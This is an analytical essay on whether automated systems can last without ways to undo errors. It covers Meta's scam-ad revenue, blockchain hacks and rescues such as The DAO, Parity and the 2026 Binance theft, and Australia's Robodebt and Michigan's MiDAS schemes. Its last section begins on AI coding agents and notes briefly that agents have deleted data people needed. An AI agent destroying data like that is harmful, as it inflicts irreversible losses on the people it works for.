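Meta estimated in December 2024 that it was showing users 15 billion scam ads a day that bore clear signs of fraud, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per ad. Meta had also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. These figures come from internal documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the Reuters articles. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that the documents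 gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's software bans an advertiser only if it estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. If banning were the only option, that cut-off would make sense if banning an honest advertiser were considered 19 times worse than leaving a scammer in place. Below the cut-off, Meta charges suspects more for their ads. Stone said tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

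Some victims get money back through chargebacks or Britain's refund scheme, but the platform that ran the ad does not pay. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

Reviewing each ad, rather than each impression, may well be worth the cost. If one new ad in 100 is a scam that takes $5,000 from its viewers, and a reviewer who costs $5 per ad catches half of these scams, each review saves viewers $25 on average. But a platform would pay for the reviews only if it bore more than a fifth of viewers' losses, and its share would have to be larger still to make up for the revenue it lost by rejecting scam ads.

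Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, according to its documents. Scam ads with higher legal risk alone were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to.

Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers there in 2024, about 19% of it from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned ads. A dedicated anti-fraud team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said had always been temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

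## Blockchains as a natural experiment in automation without undo

Meta can always refund an advertiser if it chooses to, but on a blockchain there is often nobody who could return the money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update together, with no company in charge. Programs on these ledgers have lent, traded and paid out billions of dollars for years without a chargeback rule or an exchange official to cancel a bad trade.

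### Finality and smart contracts

Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can practically remove a payment from the ledger. Bitcoin payments approach it gradually. Computers called miners add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block refers to the one before it. Everybody follows the version of the ledger that took the most computing work, so to erase a payment, an attacker must rebuild its block and all later ones faster than everyone else extends the ledger. An attacker who controls a share s of the computing power, below one half, and is z blocks behind has a (s/(1 − s))^z chance of ever catching up. With a tenth of the power and six blocks to make up, about an hour's worth, the chance is 1 in 531,441. Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing Bitcoin gives a higher chance, about 1 in 4,100, because it allows for blocks the attacker prepared secretly while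 the payee was waiting.

Since 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, has relied on validators, who deposit some of its currency, ether, for the right to vote on blocks. A block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. Reversing a final block would cost the validators responsible at least a third of all the deposited ether.

These protections work against an attacker, but not against a majority of participants who agree to change the rules. Courts can also order a person to return money, so finality on a blockchain is a matter of degree, as McKenzie argues it is for all payments.

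A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by itself. Suppose a borrower deposits ether worth $1,500 in a lending contract and borrows $1,000 in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each. If the ether falls below, say, $1,250, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount. Nobody approves the sale. The borrower signed her own deposit, but she doesn't review what the contract does with it. Aave, the largest such lender, held about $26 billion in deposits in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *A $285 Million Crypto Hack and Falling Rates Rock DeFi World* (2026). (DeFi, short for decentralised finance, is the industry's name for financial services that run on smart contracts.)

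If lasting automation needs a way to repair errors, by undoing them, compensating for them or pooling the losses, then smart contracts without one should have failed, or their users should have brought back human approval of transactions. Alternatively, somebody may have added a repair mechanism later, which would fit the claim that automation needs repair but count against the claim that repair has to come first. It is harder to test whether repair is sufficient, because blockchains offer so little of it. One test is to compare stablecoins, which an issuer can freeze, with ether, which nobody can freeze. If repair lets people stop checking, they should check ether transfers more closely than stablecoin transfers.

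### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. In the spring of 2016 people sent its smart contract about 12 million ether, roughly one in seven of all that existed, and received tokens with which to vote on investments. Investors who disagreed with the others could move their share into a new contract. On 17 June an attacker withdrew the same share repeatedly, using a program that asked for another payout each time it received one. This worked because the fund's contract paid out before it updated the investor's balance. Fortune (2026) puts the loss at about $60 million, when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion.

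The attacker couldn't spend the money immediately. Under The DAO's rules, withdrawn ether had to stay in the new contract for 27 days, and moving it after that required a proposal and at least another week of waiting. That gave everyone else about five weeks to respond. Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same flaw to take ether out before other thieves could, but only partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016).

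Ethereum's developers then wrote a change to the software that would move the ether without its holder's signature. The change would take effect only if the people running the network installed it. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation couldn't make the choice alone. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

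The change took effect on 20 July. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that about 85% of miners adopted it and that it moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. It left every other payment since the theft in place. Investors could recover nearly everything, but Value The Markets' *Remembering The DAO Hack* reports that they never claimed about 75,000 ether, which in 2026 became a fund for Ethereum's security worth nearly $220 million.

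Some miners refused to adopt the altered ledger and continued the original, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawal is still valid. They held that code is law and that a majority shouldn't be able to take anyone's coins. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation's resources to the altered ledger, which has since grown far larger than the original. Most users evidently didn't mind that a vote had overridden finality once, though the foundation's backing must explain part of the difference in size.

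*Can You Undo It?*, which sets three requirements for exact undo, helps explain why the rescue worked. The ledger fully recorded the earlier state, and the delay kept the attacker from passing the ether to anyone else. The third requirement, the power to restore the earlier state without anybody's help, was missing until a majority of miners supplied it.

### The Parity wallets

Parity, a software company, wrote a wallet that moved ether only when several people had signed. In July 2017 a thief used a flaw in it to steal about $30 million. Parity published a corrected version the next day. Hundreds of wallets then came to rely on the code in a single shared contract, which nobody had claimed ownership of. In August a contributor suggested a change that would have fixed this, but Parity treated it as a convenience to add later.

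On 6 November an anonymous user took ownership of the shared contract and deleted it. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote. The 587 wallets that depended on it held 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million, and could no longer send any of it.

No thief had the money, so restoring the code would have taken nothing from anyone, and there was no deadline. A developer proposed restoring it in April 2018. In another vote weighted by holdings, about 55% of the ether was cast against the proposal. Ethereum's developers never adopted it, and the ether is still stuck.

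The Parity repair was the easier of the two, but it didn't happen. The DAO had held one ether in seven, while the Parity wallets held about one in 190, most of it belonging to a single project, so few voters had a stake in the outcome. Many also feared another split, or that anyone with a large enough loss could then ask for a rewrite. The recovery rate r in the review rule was zero because the people who could have undone the loss didn't want to.

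### Cetus and a vote among validators

Sui is a newer blockchain with about a hundred validators. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui run by smart contract. The exchange's code checked very large numbers against the wrong limit, so the attacker could deposit one unit of a token, receive credit for an enormous deposit and withdraw other people's money.

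The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze the other $162 million within hours. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators holding two-thirds of the deposited currency, so those with just over a third can block an account by ignoring its transactions. A week later, validators with 90.9% of the deposits voted to return the money. A software upgrade then allowed two transfers from the attacker's accounts, without the attacker's signature, to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a code-auditing firm controlled jointly.

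Cetus reopened on 8 June. It put $7 million of its own money and a $30 million loan from the foundation into its trading pools, which brought them back to between 85% and 99% of their earlier value, and promised its own tokens towards the rest. The rescue combined reversal with compensation, as a bank might after a failed recall. It took 17 days, about half as long as The DAO's. Critics objected that validators could use the same power to empty anyone's account.

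### Freezes and halts in 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves emptied the internet-connected wallets of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges keep money in such wallets so that software can pay customers' withdrawals without a person signing each one. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the analysis firm TRM Labs put the loss at $6.36 billion, most of it taken within about 20 minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice blamed North Korean hackers in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), but North Korea's mission to the UN has denied involvement.

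Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, blocked $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep. Three minutes later Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, blocked $823 million. By 00:30 UTC the next day, companies had stopped about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen money. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to block them. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not the $296 million of XRP, a currency its founders created.

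Binance told CBS News on 30 October that it had begun recovering assets for users (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026). Three weeks later it had not disclosed how much had come back. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an independent investigator's estimate that $32 million had been recovered, about 0.5% of the theft. The Arbitrum network's security council took that money out of a thief's wallet, but it stays locked until Arbitrum's token holders vote on it.

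Freezing stolen money stops the thief from spending it but does not return it to its owner. Circle can block an address but cannot move the tokens in it. Marquez (2026), in *Binance Hack*, explains that Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens to the US government if a court orders forfeiture of the $1.1 billion now blocked across 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Other claimants can come forward first, and the money would go to the government rather than directly to Binance. In Abu Dhabi, Binance has also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion. Binance can serve the order by sending it to wallets on the blockchain, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. A holder who ignores the order can still move bitcoin, however.

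Binance's customers got their balances back anyway. The exchange said that by 13 November it had replaced everything from its own funds, its emergency fund and an insurance fund for futures traders. This compensation depended on Binance having enough money to pay. The freeze on deposits also harmed customers who had borrowed to trade. They couldn't add money to their accounts, so Binance's software closed their positions.

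Validators and councils also stepped in elsewhere that year. In April attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project on Ethereum, and nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's council moved about $71 million of it beyond their reach, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). In September somebody spent $20,200 on voting tokens and used them to take over two applications holding $9.5 million. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that validators of a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, halted the whole network for about 24 hours and moved the attacker's coins to a shared wallet. The attacker got away with $1.8 million. That month the operators of Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, also halted it after somebody withdrew about $320 million in bitcoin and left a note claiming good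 intentions, according to White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*.

The next table counts all money frozen or recovered, whether or not it has reached its owners. The Binance row uses later figures from the analysis firm Elliptic.

| Event | Taken or locked | Frozen or taken back | Share | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | $60 million | $60 million | 100% | Most of Ethereum's miners |
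| Parity wallets, 2017 | $150 million | Nothing | 0% | Nobody |
| Bybit, an exchange, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $43 million | 3% | Companies |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | 73% | Sui's validators |
| Kelp DAO, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% | Arbitrum's council |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% | Mostly stablecoin issuers |

The share of stolen funds recovered depends less on the size of the theft than on what the thief held and how fast it moved. After the Bybit theft, some people asked Ethereum to repeat its 2016 rescue of The DAO's ether. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, explained that it couldn't because the Bybit thieves were already trading their ether, whereas The DAO's had sat in one place for weeks. Rewriting the ledger would have undone the purchases of people who had nothing to do with the theft.

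### What grew in place of undo

Developers pay specialists to audit a smart contract before releasing it. An audit is human review of the program rather than of each decision, so it costs little per transaction. A $100,000 audit of a contract that handles a million transactions costs ten cents per transaction. But one missed flaw affects every user at once. Several firms had audited Cetus before an attacker exploited a flaw in its code.

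Deliberate time delays have spread since The DAO. Compound, another lender, makes changes to its code wait at least two days after a vote so that users who dislike a change can leave first. Arbitrum holds withdrawals to Ethereum for about a week so that anyone can challenge a false one. These delays show the value of waiting that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described, but many Arbitrum users pay a middleman a fee to advance them the money at once.

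Human review came back for the largest holdings. Exchanges keep most of their customers' coins in wallets that need several people's signatures. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page on which Bybit's signers, including the chief executive, read the transaction. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the thieves control of about $1.5 billion. As at Citibank, several people checked and none caught the problem. Kelp DAO, by contrast, had too few checks. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, the attackers needed only a single verification of a fake message to obtain its tokens.

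The nearest thing to a chargeback on a blockchain is now a stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens. The token's contract contains a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer can add another with one transaction. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address on Ethereum and issue new ones. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens. But a freeze lacks most of the protections a cardholder has. The issuer does not owe the victim provisional credit within days, and it has no merchant's bank to collect the money from.

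Freezing also has to be quick. White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* reports that issuers froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen from the exchange Bitget, less than a tenth of one percent, because the thieves had already swapped the rest. The Binance thieves sold $325 million of Tether's stablecoin for ether worth about $285 million, giving up roughly 12% of the money to hold something that nobody could freeze. That loss is a fairly direct measure of what finality was worth to them.

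Mutual cover against smart contract failure exists, but few people buy it. The best-known provider, Nexus Mutual, began in 2019. Members pay a yearly premium, commonly a few percent of the covered sum, into a shared pool. After a failure, other members vote on whether to pay the claim. By 2025 it had paid about $18 million in claims, a twelfth of what the Cetus attacker took in one day. Its active cover that year was well under 1% of the more than $100 billion held in smart contracts.

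Price is one likely reason. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that interest rates on some popular crypto loans had fallen close to those on government bonds. A depositor who earns 4% on $10,000 makes $400 a year, and cover at 2.5% would cost $250 of that. The risks are also hard to pool because contracts share code, as the Parity wallets did, and hold each other's tokens. The Kelp attackers deposited their stolen tokens at Aave as collateral, and fear of losses there set off a $10 billion run by depositors, including people who had never used Kelp. Aave's founder and allied projects then organized a rescue using their own ether. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) describes ad hoc negotiations and worries that people who expect a rescue will take more risks, a problem known as moral hazard.

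### Tokens that someone could reverse

In 2022 the Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed tokens whose transfers could be reversed for a short period, such as a few days. The victim of a theft would send evidence to a panel of judges, who would vote quickly on whether to freeze the tokens. After a slower hearing, the judges would return the tokens to the victim or unfreeze them. The contract would trace stolen tokens between accounts, so if the thief had kept 40 of 100 tokens and sent 60 to a second account, it would freeze 40 in the first account and 60 in the second.

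The second account might belong to someone who had sold the thief a car in good faith. That seller would be as blameless as the firms that traded with Knight Capital. A careful seller would wait until the reversal period ended before handing over the car, so payments in the token would lose much of their speed. The same researchers addressed this problem in 2023 with a market where holders could swap tokens that could still be reversed for settled ones, at a price that reflects the risk.

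Circle tried a narrower design, called Refund Protocol, in April 2025. A buyer's stablecoins sit in a contract for an agreed time, and an arbiter can only release them to the seller or return them to the buyer. This is closer to a chargeback than the Stanford proposal is because it doesn't touch third parties, though the seller has to wait to be sure of the money. In September 2025 Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that the company was considering whether some transactions could be reversible, but still wanted settlement to be final. In their November 2026 complaint over the Binance money, US prosecutors wrote that Circle "does not have the technical ability" to transfer the frozen tokens, so the company's main product still had no way to reverse a payment.

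### How much the experiment proves

Automation can last without a reliable way to reverse or compensate losses. Aave has run without a dispute process since 2020, and other contracts have done so for longer, with cover for only a small fraction of the money in them. Losses were large but didn't bring back human review of ordinary transactions. *North Korean hackers stole record $2 billion in crypto in 2025* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted $3.4 billion in thefts that year. Some victims were rescued, which is evidence for the view that automation depends on making losses good. Users of The DAO and Cetus recovered most of their money, and Binance covered its customers. But nobody could have counted on a rescue beforehand, and the owners of the Parity wallets didn't get one.

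The timing also counts against this explanation. Developers and companies added most of the delays, refund schemes and cover against losses after contracts were holding other people's money. People also don't seem to check transfers of freezable tokens less carefully than transfers of ether. The same wallets and contracts handle both, and large holders require several signatures for either.

These results are hard to generalize because crypto users chose a system without human review. Aave's depositors sought out a lender with no staff to ask and accepted the risk for a chance to earn interest. Someone who wants to be able to dispute a payment can use a card. A patient whose insurer uses software to refuse claims didn't choose that system, so crypto users' tolerance is weak evidence of what patients would accept or a court would allow. The developers who write the contracts also usually lose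 little when a depositor's money disappears, so a low b in the review rule could be another explanation for the missing reviewers.

Large thefts also complicate the comparison, because they make errors on a blockchain look harder to repair than many of them are. Unlike thieves, honest recipients often return the money. In September 2023 the stablecoin company Paxos accidentally paid a fee of almost 20 bitcoin, about $500,000, to send roughly $2,000. The mining pool that received the fee returned it, although no rule of Bitcoin required this, much as banks resolve a misdirected wire by phone.

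The collapse in ether's price on 12 March 2020 is closer to the software errors in the other cases. Maker, a lending system on Ethereum, auctioned off borrowers' collateral when its value fell too low. The network was so congested that few bidders got through, and some won with bids of zero. Borrowers lost about $8.3 million of ether this way, although no one had hacked the system. An American stock exchange would probably have cancelled trades at such prices, but Maker had no exchange official to do so, and that September holders of its voting tokens voted against compensating the borrowers. Maker extended the bidding time from ten minutes to six hours but kept the auctions automatic, with no person approving sales.

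## Automated government debt notices in Australia and Michigan

Unlike crypto users, who chose a system without reviewers, people who claimed welfare in Australia or unemployment benefits in Michigan did not choose the software used to accuse them of taking too much money. They had a legal right to contest the accusation, as patients do when an insurer refuses a claim, but this right corrected few errors. Australia still used its method for more than four years and Michigan for almost two, which suggests that governments can keep automated systems running without a working way to correct errors.

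### How averaging produced a debt

Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could see from tax records what someone had earned over a longer period, often a whole year. From July 2015, it divided those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department presumed the person had under-reported their income and owed money back. Australians call the scheme Robodebt.

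In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only for the 13 fortnights without work, truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 each time. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, she would get only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% "recovery fee" brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

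Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total and would owe the A$5,850. The two people look the same in the tax record. Averaging works for steady pay, but for decades the law had encouraged people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, where pay is unsteady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* counts more than 20 amendments since 1980 that did so.

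Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the report, the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned the same year that such debts might not be lawful.

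### The check that moved to the recipient

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), an Australian judge, explains in the lecture *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that a compliance officer used to examine the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and her employer for details. Under Robodebt, officers stopped asking, and the department sent the recipient an income figure and left her to disprove it. If she didn't reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it raised a debt. It then took money out of her later benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

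To disprove the figure, people might have to find payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% never responded to the department, far more than it had assumed when estimating the savings. Managers decided not to send the head of the department a written briefing on the results.

The people who did reply corrected many errors, doing the checking that officers used to do, but without pay. About a fifth of the people who got a first letter in the second half of 2016 ended up with no debt, as did nearly half under a later version of the scheme.

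Robodebt was fully automated for only part of its existence. Staff ran the process by hand in the first year, and the online system started in July 2016. From 2017 an employee had to complete a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. This helped little because an employee who applies the average correctly still gets the wrong answer. In the following years the department used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, saw the flaw. She warned her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

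### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first level heard these cases in private, without the department present. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 this level questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling but continued to average other recipients' income.

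It could do this because a first-level ruling settled only one person's case and the tribunal did not publish it, so other recipients never heard of it. If the department had appealed to the second level, the decision would usually have been published. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. Even if all 431 rulings had cancelled a debt, the tribunal would have helped only about one in 1,000 of these people. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, but each ruling could cancel only one debt and left the method in use. The judge in an earlier stage of the case, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*,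 said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court for a final answer.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had also missed the problem and reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people. The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

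Lawsuits ended the scheme. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

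### Fraud findings without a person

Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud, a more serious charge than owing money. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent people with discrepancies a short questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If someone didn't answer within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as an admission, it recorded a finding of fraud.

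MiDAS also averaged wages. If someone worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost their job and then claimed benefits, the agency spread their wages over all 13 weeks, so they seemed to have been working while claiming. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a data-loading fault left the US$47 million system without some of the information it needed to assess cases.

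The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, plus interest, so an accusation over US$2,000 could lead to a bill for US$10,000 before interest. The state collected the money by seizing tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that a claimant might receive five or six notices from MiDAS about a single case and then face a fraud accusation for each one.

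### What the state found when it looked again

Under pressure from Michigan congressman Sander Levin, the state re-examined 22,427 of the roughly 53,600 cases from this period. The Associated Press (2017) reports that the finding of fraud was wrong in 93% of these re-examined cases, all of which the computer had decided on its own. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 cases that the computer had flagged but staff had helped to decide.

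The difference gives a rough idea of how much the staff helped. If both groups began with 93 false accusations for every 7 true ones, staff would have had to throw out about 87 of the 93 to bring the share of false findings down to 47.5%. They may have thrown out far fewer, because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random and the ones they handled may have been stronger to begin with.

Many of the errors that staff missed came from agency policy. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in their group, and an employee who followed the agency's method would have repeated the mistake. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency now reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers were slow to do.

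By August 2017 Michigan had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud cases in which the accused had not appealed, and reversed about 44,000, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The review gave an error rate for unchallenged decisions, which appeals in health insurance can't provide. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, so some could not appeal in time.

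### What refunds repaired

| | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Demands later withdrawn | At least A$1.763 billion, from about 433,000 people | About 44,000 fraud findings |
| Money | About A$751 million collected from about 381,000 people | More than US$20.8 million refunded |
| First settlement | A$112 million, 2021 | US$20 million, 2022 |
| Second settlement | Up to A$548.5 million, 2026 | None |

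Australia cancelled the averaged debts and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected. The 2021 settlement, which the minister Bill Shorten described as interest on that money, came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid. The Royal Commission then published documents suggesting that officials knew averaging was unlawful, or didn't care. Claimants used them to reopen the case, and the Federal Court approved a much larger settlement in June 2026.

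The new deal sets aside A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. After the litigation funder takes A$35 million, that leaves an average of about A$3,500 each. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving further loss. People with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment, but the last of those payments may not arrive until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The compensation won't count as income, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Otherwise the payments could have cut people's benefits again.

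Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that the accused could sue for damages, and the state agreed to the US$20 million settlement a few months later. The accused had waited nearly nine years for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Refunds work for someone who paid a few hundred dollars and could afford it. They do much less for people who went without food or fell ill. The 2026 settlement caps compensation for a psychiatric illness at A$50,000. Some of the people Michigan accused went bankrupt, and a bankruptcy can stay on a credit report for up to ten years even if the state drops the accusation. Michigan owed a refund in only 13% of the first cases it reversed in 2017, often because it had never collected the penalty. People in the other cases got no money back, although the state had listed them as frauds for about two years or longer.

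The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Jonathan Beach, the judge who approved the settlement, said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

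### What the agencies stood to gain

Until they were sued, both agencies gained money from their errors, so b in the review rule (the agency's share of an error's cost) was negative. In the example above, the department gains A$6,435 from a woman who owes nothing. To check, it would have had to pay an officer to telephone her employer, and the call would have shown that there was no debt to collect. In Michigan, penalties meant an error could bring in five times the benefit in dispute.

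Michigan also needed money. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. Gray worried that the agency was producing fraud findings to bring in more federal dollars. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, accused the state of "balancing the books" on the poorest and the jobless. These accusations come from the agency's opponents and don't show what its managers intended.

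Both governments said they wanted to stop fraud and recover overpayments, which are legitimate aims. Some Australians with averaged debts did owe money, and on recalculation some owed more than they had paid. The Royal Commission also found no evidence that the two officials who first proposed averaging knew at the time that it was unlawful. But it heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, and in its 2015 budget the government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A department interested only in genuine overpayments would have had good reason to act on its own finding that 95% of averaged debts were inaccurate.

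Part of the explanation is also that the compliance branch was under pressure to handle more cases. That was a good reason to let software look for discrepancies, but it doesn't explain why the department treated a recipient's failure to respond as proof of a debt. This saved the department work only because recipients paid for the mistakes.

The scheme eventually cost the government more than it saved. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971.4 million to run and unwind and had saved A$406.2 million. The New Daily now puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. But taxpayers bore that cost years later, so it gave the ministers and officials of 2015 little reason to keep the checks.

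These cases show that a government can remove human review without a working remedy, as long as other people bear the losses. They are weaker evidence that such automation can last, since Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings after 22 months and Australia gave up averaging after a little over four years. The lack of a working remedy partly explains why both systems ended, since the lawsuits in Australia were the first remedy to address the averaging method itself. But faster refunds would not have saved either system, because the governments had no legal basis for most of the accusations.

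### What each government changed

Michigan restored human review in August 2015, and since then only trained staff may find that a claimant committed fraud. A 2017 agreement in federal court confirmed this. The effect was unclear at first, and John Philo of the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. The state also initially argued that it could not reopen cases more than a year old, which Levin disputed after consulting the US Department of Labor. In 2019 the governor put Gray, who had helped to expose the false accusations, in charge of the agency, but MiDAS stayed in use. As director, Gray told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people who received benefits had been "baked into the system".

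Australia focused on making corrections in one case reach others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, published rules that outside experts could examine and a body to audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted its 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. In October 2024, a new tribunal replaced the old one. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems in its cases and publish rulings with significant legal conclusions. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a hearing, and a panel of senior members can issue decisions that later cases must take into account.

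Kyrou thinks these rules would have brought Robodebt to the panel by about March 2017, when Carney ruled against it, but concedes that a department could still avoid the panel's decision by offering to settle first.

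## AI agents that change code and databases

Programmers had ways to undo mistakes long before AI agents began writing code. A developer whose agent breaks a program can often restore an earlier version in seconds, whereas people with unlawful Robodebts waited years for compensation. If the repair explanation holds anywhere, it should hold for software. It holds fairly well for program files but less well for live databases, where agents have deleted data that people needed and undo features often covered less than users thought.

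### What the existing tools restore

Version control software, usually Git, keeps every version of a project's files that a developer has saved, or "committed". Staged deployment means trying a change on a test copy or a few users before releasing it to everyone. A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank's software takes $100 from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database cancels the withdrawal.

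| Tool | What it restores | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Any committed version of the files | Files nobody committed, and the live database |
| Staged deployment | The previous version of the program | Data that the new version has already changed |
| Database transaction | The data as it stood when the transaction began | The moment the program makes the changes permanent |
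| Backup | All the data, as of the last copy | Everything that changed after the copy |
| Compensating action | An acceptable state, such as a cancelled booking | Fees, delays and effects that no second action can offset |

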